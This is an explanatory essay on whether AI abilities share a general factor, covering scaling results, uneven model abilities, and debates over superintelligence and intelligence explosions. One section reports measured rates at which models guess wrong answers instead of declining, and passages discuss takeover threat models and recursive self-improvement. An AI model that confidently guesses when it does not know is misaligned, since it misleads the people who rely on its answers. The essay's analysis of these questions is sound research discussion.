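score = a × log(compute) + b

The values of a and b differ between families because some training recipes make better use of compute than others. Within one family, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. This rule accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance within each family, including some trained mainly on code or on many languages. However, a family often has only three to five models, and a straight line easily fits so few points.

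If compute acts like a latent cause, it should raise each score in proportion to its loading. A rise in the first component doesn't show that it does. Hardy and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they estimated separately how the general factor and the benchmark-specific factors change with model size. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 in the general factor. Five of the six specific factors changed by between −0.08 and 0.13. The sixth, for a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.52, perhaps because larger models can store more facts.

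If size raises the general factor and leaves the specific factors unchanged, each score will rise in proportion to its loading on the general factor. Neither schooling nor working-memory training has reliably produced this pattern in people. Tuning a model to follow instructions doesn't produce it either. In the same analysis, such tuning was associated with a rise of 1.82 in the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark and a fall of 0.22 in the general factor. It seems mainly to raise one score, whereas greater size tends to raise them all. Burnell and colleagues had also found that tuned models tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. The results for models all come from comparing existing ones, which may differ in ways the statistical adjustments miss, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

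In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) interprets the link with size differently. He concludes that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for size and that separate capabilities explain the scores better. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks and first found a dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. He then rescaled the scores, because they level off near the minimum and maximum, and included each model's number of parameters in the analysis. This produced three factors instead of a dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

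Rescaling the scores without adding size produced almost the same split, 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so adding size can't be what broke up the general factor. The new model predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than PCA did, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Kearns controlled for size directly, the mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. An equally weighted total of the 19 tasks would still capture about 51 per cent of the variance, down from 66 per cent. Size therefore accounts for part of the general factor, but much of it remains. In Ilić's data, too, the number of parameters predicted only about 23 per cent of the variance in g. Parameter counts are an imperfect measure of compute, since a small model can be trained on a lot of text, but data quality and training methods probably matter as well.

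The general factor could be real even if it correlated perfectly with model size, just as a room's temperature is real even if it always follows the thermostat setting. If larger models do better because they have more of some general ability, controlling for size also removes some of the variation in that ability.

Compute is therefore a common cause of AI scores in the sense that more of it improves performance on many different tasks. But it isn't the counterpart of g as Spearman understood it, because it is a resource developers use in training, not a property of the finished model. It is more like good nutrition or years of schooling, which can improve many abilities without being abilities themselves. All the scores would rise whether extra compute strengthened one general capacity or let a model learn thousands of separate skills, like Thomson's bonds.

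A more revealing experiment would be to give a model extra training in one subject and test it in others. If extra training in programming also made it better at law and chemistry, that would suggest a shared ability. If it improved only at programming, the skills would look more separate, even if more compute normally improved all of them together.

The effect of compute also depends on what a model is learning. Epoch AI mentions AlphaGo, a Google program that was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. More compute would only have made it better at Go. Language models improve at many things because developers train them on text about almost everything and then add training for the skills they want. A collection of separate programs for Go, translation and weather forecasting, each with its own training budget, might have no general factor.

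## How uneven are the abilities of current AI systems?

The general factor among AI models reflects only how they differ from one another, so it misses any weakness they all share. Suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 in law and 10, 15 and 20 in map reading. The two tests correlate perfectly, and one component captures all the variance, yet every model scores 70 points lower in map reading. If no model can do a task at all, they all score zero and the task can't correlate with any other.

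AI systems can therefore show a strong general factor and still have strengths and weaknesses very unlike a person's. In November 2026, AI helped settle the most famous open problem in mathematics, but leading models still sometimes miscounted the objects in a picture.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step of a proof. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers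 accepted the proof.

Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The work took months, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in Torres' *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). The same report contrasts this with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's help. Progress has also been fast. In August, Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude found a new partial result but could not resolve the hypothesis.

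### Easy questions that models get wrong

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The team looked for simple questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts. Four people tried each original question without tools, and the team kept it only if at least three got it right. Each question is one of four versions that differ in details such as names or layout.

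On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. A stricter measure counts a family of four questions as solved only if the model answers each one correctly in all four attempts. By that measure, the same five models solved an average of 86 per cent of the families, and the weakest of the 18 models solved 19 per cent. In nearly every family, every model got at least one of the sixteen attempts right.

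Some of this drop is expected, because one mistake in sixteen answers fails the whole family. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 per cent of questions correctly. If its mistakes had been random, it would have solved 0.978¹⁶, or 70 per cent, of the families. It actually solved 92 per cent, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. The human volunteers got 91 per cent of the original questions right, and nobody asked them to repeat the test, so the results don't show that people are more reliable than the best models.

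People and models find different questions hard. Among all the questions the team considered, people did best on visual ones (84 per cent) and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones (76 per cent). Models had the opposite order on the final set, with 83 per cent on visual questions and 98 per cent on mathematical ones. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64.

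Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised the share of mathematical families it solved consistently from 55 to 98 per cent, but raised the share of visual families only from 67 to 70 per cent.

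These same results contain a strong general factor. We can calculate six correlations from the 18 models' consistency scores in four broad categories, and they range from 0.77 to 0.98. The first component therefore captures at least 90 per cent of the variance. Yet the average model solved 81 per cent of the families in mathematics, 72 per cent in reasoning and language, 58 per cent in spatial tasks and 54 per cent in vision.

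Models even share failures on individual questions. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the models made few errors on the other three. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found similar agreement among 46 downloadable models on everyday questions about cause and effect. People made many of the same mistakes on those questions, so people can also have a weakness that all models share.

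A test by Haznitrama and colleagues shows a difference between people and models more clearly. Players search a set of boxes for hidden tokens and should not reopen a box they have found empty. People mainly struggled to remember their earlier moves, and their scores rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see a record of those moves. The models had this record from the start, but several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures, although the text contained no extra information.

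### A profile with a zero in it

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) measured a wider range of abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
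|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A person who could do mathematics at GPT-5's level but could not form a new lasting memory would have a serious brain injury. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it does not learn from its work as an employee does. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers often disguise this by feeding the model large amounts of text each time it is used. The scores are from 2025 and describe models well behind the current ones, so they are a poor guide to today's totals.

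### How often do models guess?

Some traits vary widely between models but do not track their general ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. It then takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This guessing rate ranged from 4 to 59 per cent in the firm's reports of October and November 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

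| Model | Humanity's First Exam, single try | Humanity's First Exam, families solved consistently | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96% | 81% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94% | 77% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 63% | 50% |

The best and worst of these four models on Humanity's First Exam both guess at least half the time, while the two in the middle rarely do. Four models are too few to establish that guessing is unrelated to ability, but they show that a very capable model can guess often or rarely. The two that rarely guess both come from Google, which suggests that a developer's training choices affect guessing more than the model's ability does.

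A model with a high guessing rate can still make few mistakes if it can answer most questions correctly. A model that can correctly answer 90 of 100 questions and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest makes about six mistakes, while one that can correctly answer 30 and guesses on 11 per cent of the rest makes about eight. But the first model is riskier to rely on for a question it can't answer, because it is more likely to guess.

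### Tasks with and without an answer key

Proofs are unusually easy to mark. A developer can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times, check each attempt with a program such as Lean, and use training to reinforce the successful ones. No program can mark a research proposal this way, because the proposal's value may not be clear until somebody has done the research.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect rapid progress to continue and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more alarming conclusion from much the same distinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*,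 quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which Yudkowsky thinks includes making better AI. Yudkowsky and Kapoor et al. disagree partly over how much of AI research has results that a developer can quickly test.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research proposals, a skill that is hard to grade. Models chose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs on AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for random guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

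With 92 pairs, luck alone typically moves a score by about five points, and the best model was only about twice that far above chance. The rerun therefore doesn't establish that newer models are worse, but it shows no sign of the improvement we would expect from their performance in mathematics if one ability governed both. The human figure also leaves much room for disagreement, so part of what the models lack may be the experts' particular tastes.

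The division between checkable and open-ended tasks doesn't explain all the unevenness. A count of the mugs in a picture can be checked as easily as the answer to a sum, and developers could produce millions of pictures with known answers. Success rates also vary among checkable tasks in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well the company's coding agents do such research without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the software that runs finished models, even though developers can test that software too.

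### Are the gaps closing?

One view is that the weaknesses are temporary and will disappear as models get larger and better. The other is that they result from training methods and will last until those methods change. Kelly and colleagues report results for four pairs of older and newer versions of the same model, which allow a rough comparison of mathematics and vision. The figures are the share of families that each model solved consistently.

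| Model | Mathematics | Vision | Difference in points | Vision failure rate divided by mathematics failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.3% | 67.9% | 25.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 96.0% | 81.7% | 14.3 | 4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% | 40.3 | 2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% | 20.9 | 2.3 |
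| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.6% | 29.2% | 40.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.8% | 42.0% | 34.8 | 2.5 |

The gap in points between mathematics and vision shrank in all four pairs, and by roughly half in three of them. But this gap tends to shrink as mathematics scores approach 100 per cent, since vision has more room to improve. Failure rates, by contrast, fell by a similar proportion in both subjects in three pairs. Between the two Astra models, they fell by a larger proportion in mathematics, although this comparison depends on very few mathematical failures by the newer model. Vision is clearly improving, which matters more for most practical purposes than whether it is catching up with mathematics.

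The mathematics in Humanity's First Exam is also easy by design, so it can't show how much stronger the models have become at hard mathematics. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) find that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. If tests stop measuring gains in a model's strongest abilities, its abilities can look more even while the real gap between its best and worst grows.

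The evidence for lasting gaps is stronger for research judgement and long-term memory. Newer models did not score higher on TASTE, and GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing memories despite large gains elsewhere, though both comparisons are small. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. This is rapid improvement on work that is much closer to a real job than an exam question is, but it does not show whether the agents' weakest areas improved as fast as their strongest.

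Several observations would help to separate the two views:

- Kelly and colleagues chose questions that defeated models available in the first half of 2026. Someone could repeat their procedure with today's best models. If simple questions that defeat them turn out to be much rarer, the weaknesses are disappearing. If they are just as easy to find, developers have mostly repaired the old ones.
- A developer could increase a model's training compute without adding material aimed at vision. An improvement in vision as large as the one between recent versions would favour scale as the explanation. Otherwise the credit probably belongs to targeted training, which would have to continue for each new weakness.
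- A version of TASTE with a thousand pairs would reduce the typical effect of luck to under two points. If scores rose from one generation to the next along with mathematics, judgement would merely be behind. If mathematics kept improving and judgement stayed near chance, training on problems with checkable answers would not be teaching models to judge proposals.

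## Does superintelligence require intelligence to be one quantity?

A model that can prove famous theorems but miscounts coffee mugs has no obvious place on a scale from less to more intelligent. Some critics conclude that superintelligence makes no sense, because there is no single scale on which a machine could be far above us. Others agree that intelligence has many parts but think a machine could still be better than people at nearly all of them.

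### Kelly and Davis against the single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kevin Kelly argues against the common picture of intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with a small animal near the bottom, a genius near the top and a superintelligence higher still. He compares this picture to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans at the top. Bacteria and cockroaches come from lines that have survived as long as ours, so they are just as evolved. If intelligence had a ladder, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, but nobody has a measure that does this. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

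Kelly expects AI systems to exceed us in many ways, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He argues that every design involves trade-offs, so specialised minds will always outperform a general-purpose one. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything the body can do.

Kelly's prediction that no machine will do everything better than people is hard to reconcile with his claim that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. The prediction makes sense only if we can compare machines with people, one ability at a time. Dominance requires only these comparisons, since it means being at least as good at every ability and better at some. Superintelligence is therefore a coherent idea even if Kelly is right that nobody will ever build one.

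The argument from trade-offs is better, but it compares a general system with specialists that have the same resources. Suppose a machine spreads 100 units of computing power evenly over ten abilities. A specialist that puts all 100 into one ability will beat it at that ability. But if people perform as well as a machine with 5 units on each ability, the general machine still beats them at all ten. Kelly's example from industry may reflect demand more than design, because anyone who needs to lift and to travel can buy a crane and a car. The economics of language models are different, and companies already sell single models that translate, write programs and answer legal questions.

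In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) argues that Bostrom's case for a rapid rise from human-level to far superhuman AI relies on treating intelligence as a one-dimensional, potentially infinite quantity. Bostrom writes differential equations for its growth. Davis says Bostrom would call treating intelligence this way a simplification, but that important parts of the argument become much weaker without it.

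Bostrom points out that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a mouse. He infers that AI will take far longer to get from mouse to average person than from average person to Einstein. Davis accepts the comparison but rejects the inference. He argues that we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking everyone shares, so a short distance on the scale could still take a long time to cross. He also doubts that more intelligence must bring more power. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but not necessarily more power, and a supercomputer might compare to us in the same way.

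*Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes Bostrom's remark that one could represent a system's abilities as "a hypersurface in a multidimensional space". This is a geometric version of an ability profile. Bostrom also writes that if someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might just contain a bundle of special-purpose programs for solving test questions.

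This answers the objection that Bostrom's concept needs a single scale, but it does less to answer Davis's doubts about pace. MIRI replaces the growth of "intelligence" with questions such as whether gains in programming ability would lead to further and faster gains, and whether other abilities would keep up or lag far behind. The last question makes sense only if intelligence is more than one quantity.

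### Drexler's pool of resources

The engineer Eric Drexler also thinks that talk of "an intelligence" is misleading, though he has no doubt that AI can reach superhuman levels. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, published in AI Prospects, he separates the ability to learn from the ability to do things, much as Chollet does. The two go together in people, but AI developers typically separate them by training a model, testing it and only then deploying it.

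Developers can also run millions of copies of a model, combine it with others and let models delegate tasks to one another. Drexler describes the result as "a pool of resources, not a thing", and sees no sign that it will become a single entity. *Reframing Superintelligence*, his summary of an earlier report, likewise treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

Drexler's main concern is who controls advanced AI, and he argues that a pool of resources would be easier to manage than one agent with its own plans. The possibility of such a pool also weakens Kelly's prediction. If some specialist beats people at each ability, a program that passes every task to the right specialist beats people at all of those abilities, and its users might not know that it has parts. Jobs that mix abilities, such as running a hospital, are harder because dividing up the work and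 fitting the results together is a separate skill, which a pool of superhuman specialists could still lack.

### LeCun's attack on general intelligence

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He regards the human mind as highly specialised and its generality as an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, saying people are terrible at it because they can't remember enough possible lines of play.

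Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was more impressed that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

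In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author (2026) point out that people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They add that a system with finite energy that tried to learn infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. They expect specialists to do better even when there are only a few tasks. For example, they doubt that an AI that had to fold both proteins and laundry would match the best protein-folding system, unless it contained specialised parts.

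Hassabis and Goldfeder and colleagues may both be right, because Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn without practical limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues are talking about what it can do within those limits. Superintelligence doesn't depend on either claim, because it requires a machine to beat people at the things people care about, which are far fewer than all the things that are computable.

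One of their own examples suggests this might be easier than it sounds. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human chess player in history, is not objectively good at chess, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays at a much higher level. If so, a large general system would need only a small part of its resources to beat him. The worse people are by objective standards, the less a machine has to give up to overtake them in many fields at once.

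Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal for AI research that is close to superintelligence. Their "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast it learns. A system that can learn to beat people at *any* task might not beat them at *all* tasks at once, since learning one could interfere with another. But its owners could make copies and train each for a different job. LeCun has also accepted that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent" (quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*).

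LeCun's disagreement with people who fear superintelligence is therefore largely about how it would arrive and what it would want. In October 2026 he told a meeting in Seoul that AI develops gradually across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over humanity. According to a Korean news report (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*), he also said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, which is a large exception because AI is itself software.

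### Comparisons with strength and size

In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that he thinks "intelligence" is no more mysterious than "strength". Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother is shorthand for many separate facts, such as that Tyson would win at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights. One word can cover these facts because they usually go together. The word stops being useful when they don't, and there may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. In the same way, we can say that Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler without ranking him against Beethoven.

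Alexander supports the comparison with two correlations. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlate at 0.72, and the grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate at 0.76. Intelligence looks almost as unified as strength by this measure, but the two SAT parts are a favourable pair because both are written exams that draw on schooling. The seven more varied tests in UK Biobank had an average correlation of only 0.23, partly because they were short.

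A more serious objection is that AI systems differ in design much more than people do. Nearly everyone has a memory for past events, a grasp of language and some control over their hands, so tests mostly measure how well these shared components work. An AI system may lack a component altogether. It makes little sense to ask whether a language model is smarter than a self-driving car. The word "intelligence" is useful for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, which were built in similar ways, but much less useful for comparing either with a self-driving car.

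Alexander would reply that AI systems have shared ingredients too. He thinks of a mind as a "blob" of neural network, which does better at a wide range of tasks if it is larger, better arranged and trained on more data. This fits the evidence that more training compute raises many benchmark scores. But making the blob larger doesn't supply a missing component. Without a camera, for example, it still can't see. The objection shows that we can't assume a high score in one field will come with high scores elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out building a system that has all the components, each better than ours.

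*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* is a parody that applies to size the objection that intelligence has many dimensions. In the passage quoted in AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* (2025), the parody argues that "human-level largeness" is undefined because it might refer to height, volume, weight or any of infinitely many other measures, and that any future machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. The conclusion is absurd because a cruise ship is larger than a person by every measure people normally use.

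The parody is a good reply to the inference that nothing can be far ahead of us because there are many measures of intelligence. It doesn't answer the argument from trade-offs. Improving an AI at one task can make it worse at another, whereas a shipbuilder can make a hull longer without making it lighter. Engineers also know how to make things bigger, but nobody yet knows how to improve every mental ability of a machine.

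A commenter on the same post accepts that AI may become dangerous but expects each system to keep some odd weaknesses. People learn to work around their own weaknesses, for instance by turning on the light in a dark room, and a capable AI would do the same. But an AI attempting a very large task would keep running into things it does badly. On this view, a superhuman AI would look stranger than the usual picture of a machine that smoothly solves every problem.

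Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, don't think their case depends on intelligence having a single scale. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No" to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* and cite Davis as a source of the objection. They write that animal intelligence has many parts too, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. On another page, *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, they imagine a brother who composes better music and a sister who writes better novels. Neither is clearly smarter, but if one were better at one thing and the other at two thousand, they think it would be silly to insist that the two were equally smart.

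Counting skills is a weak argument because the count depends on how finely we divide them. Someone could count novel-writing as two thousand skills and composing as one. Yudkowsky and Soares make a better argument about skills "of immense practical importance". A squirrel's memory for acorns doesn't help it stop people from cutting down the forest. If machines were far ahead of humans in science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, a few remaining human advantages might matter as little. Such a lead would not require machines to be better at everything, nor would it require a general factor.

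### How likely is a lead on every ability?

Suppose two systems each have ten abilities. The levels of these abilities vary independently, following bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and neither system is better on average. The first system then has a 1 in 2 chance of being better at each ability and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being better at all ten. Superintelligence would be very unlikely if it had to come about this way.

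Now suppose that the first system's average on each ability is three standard deviations higher. The abilities are still independent, so there is no general factor among systems of either kind. The difference between two independent levels has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so a lead of 3 is 2.12 times that standard deviation. The first system therefore has a 98.3 per cent chance of scoring higher on any one ability, and a chance of 0.983¹⁰, or about 84 per cent, of scoring higher on all ten.

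| Average lead on each ability, in standard deviations | Chance of winning on one ability | Chance of winning on all of 10 | Chance of winning on all of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 76% | 6% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 92% | 44% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 84% | 18% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98% | 79% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 98% |

Winning on every ability is harder when the list is longer, but a somewhat larger lead makes up for it. A lead of five standard deviations is enough for a hundred independent abilities. Bostrom's definition is also less strict than the table, since it requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains. With a lead of two standard deviations, the first system wins on all ten abilities only 44 per cent of the time, but it wins on at least nine 82 per cent of the time.

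The size of a system's lead affects its chance of beating another system on all ten abilities much more than the correlations between those abilities do. A strong general factor makes such a result much more likely when the two systems are equally good, but only slightly more likely when one has a large lead. With a lead of three standard deviations, a system would win on all ten about 90 per cent of the time if every pair of abilities correlated at 0.5, compared with 84 per cent if the abilities were uncorrelated.

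A superintelligence also has to beat the best people, not just a typical one. If human abilities followed a bell curve all the way up, the best of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean on each of the ten abilities, and each ability would probably have a different champion. A machine would need to average about 8.4 standard deviations above the human mean to have an 84 per cent chance of beating all ten champions. That is a very large lead, but the abilities would not need a common source, because ten separate teams of engineers could each raise one of them.

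A machine that leads on everything need not have more general intelligence, because a general factor can be the result of such a lead rather than its cause. Suppose we pooled equal numbers of the ordinary systems and the improved ones and gave them all ten tests. Any two tests would correlate at 0.69, and the first principal component would capture 72 per cent of the variance. This component would mostly show which group a system belonged to. It would appear because the improved systems were better at everything, even if ten unrelated improvements had made them so.

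The calculation takes the lead as given, so it doesn't show whether anyone will achieve one. If Kelly is right that improving some abilities makes others worse, a lead on all of them would be harder to reach. It would also be expensive if engineers had to work on a hundred abilities separately. A common cause behind the abilities would make superintelligence cheaper to build, but the definition of superintelligence doesn't require one.

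### What a general factor adds

A general factor is more useful for predicting abilities that nobody has tested. If two abilities have a correlation of r and the relation between them is a straight line, then

expected level on the untested ability = r × level on the tested one,

with both levels in standard deviations from the mean. Suppose that a system is six standard deviations above the mean on a tested ability.

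| Correlation between the abilities | Expected level on the untested ability | Typical error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the correlation were 0.7, we could be confident that the system was exceptional at the untested ability too, while at 0.3 it would probably be above average but might not be remarkable. Large gaps are possible even at 0.7. The expected level would be 4.2, well below the 6.3 of the best person alive, and the system would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of reaching 6.3.

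Alexander mentions that the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If we treat Kasparov as the best chess player among eight billion people, a correlation of a little under 0.4 between chess and IQ would predict this score. One person's score can't establish a correlation, and most people never study chess seriously, but the example shows how a champion in one field can be very good, but not exceptional, on a more general measure.

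Such predictions assume that the relation stays linear far beyond the range where anyone has measured it. If the correlation weakens at high levels, as some studies of Spearman's law of diminishing returns suggest, the real level could be much lower than 4.2. The correlation also has to come from systems of the same kind as the one being predicted. If psychologists found that chess and general reasoning correlated at 0.7 in people, we couldn't use that correlation to predict Deep Blue's general reasoning from its chess skill.

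Without a general factor, a model's score on a test of one ability predicts little about its other abilities. A developer who found that a model was superhuman at programming would have to test its skill in persuasion and biology separately, and a poor score in one would be no reason to worry less about the other.

### An intelligence explosion without intelligence

I. J. Good's 1965 argument seems to depend on intelligence being one quantity more than any definition of superintelligence does. He wrote that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Those would design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

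Chalmers worked out a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It uses two abilities, G (unrelated to Spearman's g) and H. G amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more still. H is an ability we care about that rises with G. For example, G might be programming skill and H some kind of reasoning. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, it can build one that programs better still. Reasoning ability will then rise too, as long as it remains connected to programming skill.

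The formal version defines δ as the ratio by which the first such machine exceeds its human makers in G. Each later machine exceeds the one before by at least the same ratio, so after n generations

G of the latest machine ≥ δⁿ × G of the human makers.

If δ is 1.1, G improves by 10 per cent per generation and passes a hundred times the human level after 49 generations. The link between G and H can be much looser, as long as a large enough rise in G always brings any given rise in H. If a far superhuman level of H required a thousandfold rise in G, reaching it would take 73 generations.

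The argument also works if G improves only a system's ability to *create* systems with H. Chalmers's example is happiness. A better programmer might be better at designing happy systems without necessarily being happier. The argument therefore fits a world of specialists like the one LeCun and Drexler expect. A machine that was superhuman only at designing other machines could build one system for medicine and another for diplomacy. The connections need to hold only for the type of system that the machines go on building, not for all possible minds.

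Chalmers calls it a "substantive open question" how far different abilities would rise together. He thinks programming ability might explode while the ability to solve scientific or social problems does not. The evidence from current models is mixed. Benchmark scores tend to correlate strongly, but Anthropic's concentration on programming did not make its models exceptional at mathematics, and newer models were no better at judging research proposals.

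Chalmers's version still needs one quantity, because G has to be a number whose ratios mean something. "Ten per cent better at programming" is only slightly easier to interpret than "ten per cent more intelligent". MIRI suggests that programming might consist of several abilities, such as searching for possible programs and testing them efficiently. Chalmers admits that his original argument, which used a measure of intelligence, would almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. Hutter raised the same problem with units, and Chalmers answers it by requiring a measure that agrees reasonably well with our intuitions.

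The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centred on people. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers answers that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in intelligence by that measure would still matter. This seems right, and it suggests that the argument should use a practical measure, such as how long a system takes to design a better one.

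### Would the growth continue?

The self-amplifying step is the weakest part of the argument. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent improvement leads to a 5 per cent improvement in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The product of these gains (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …) approaches about 1.21, so the machines would never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the starting level. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this possibility as an objection. Chalmers replied that his argument assumes a minimum improvement at each step. That makes the argument valid, but leaves open whether the assumption is true.

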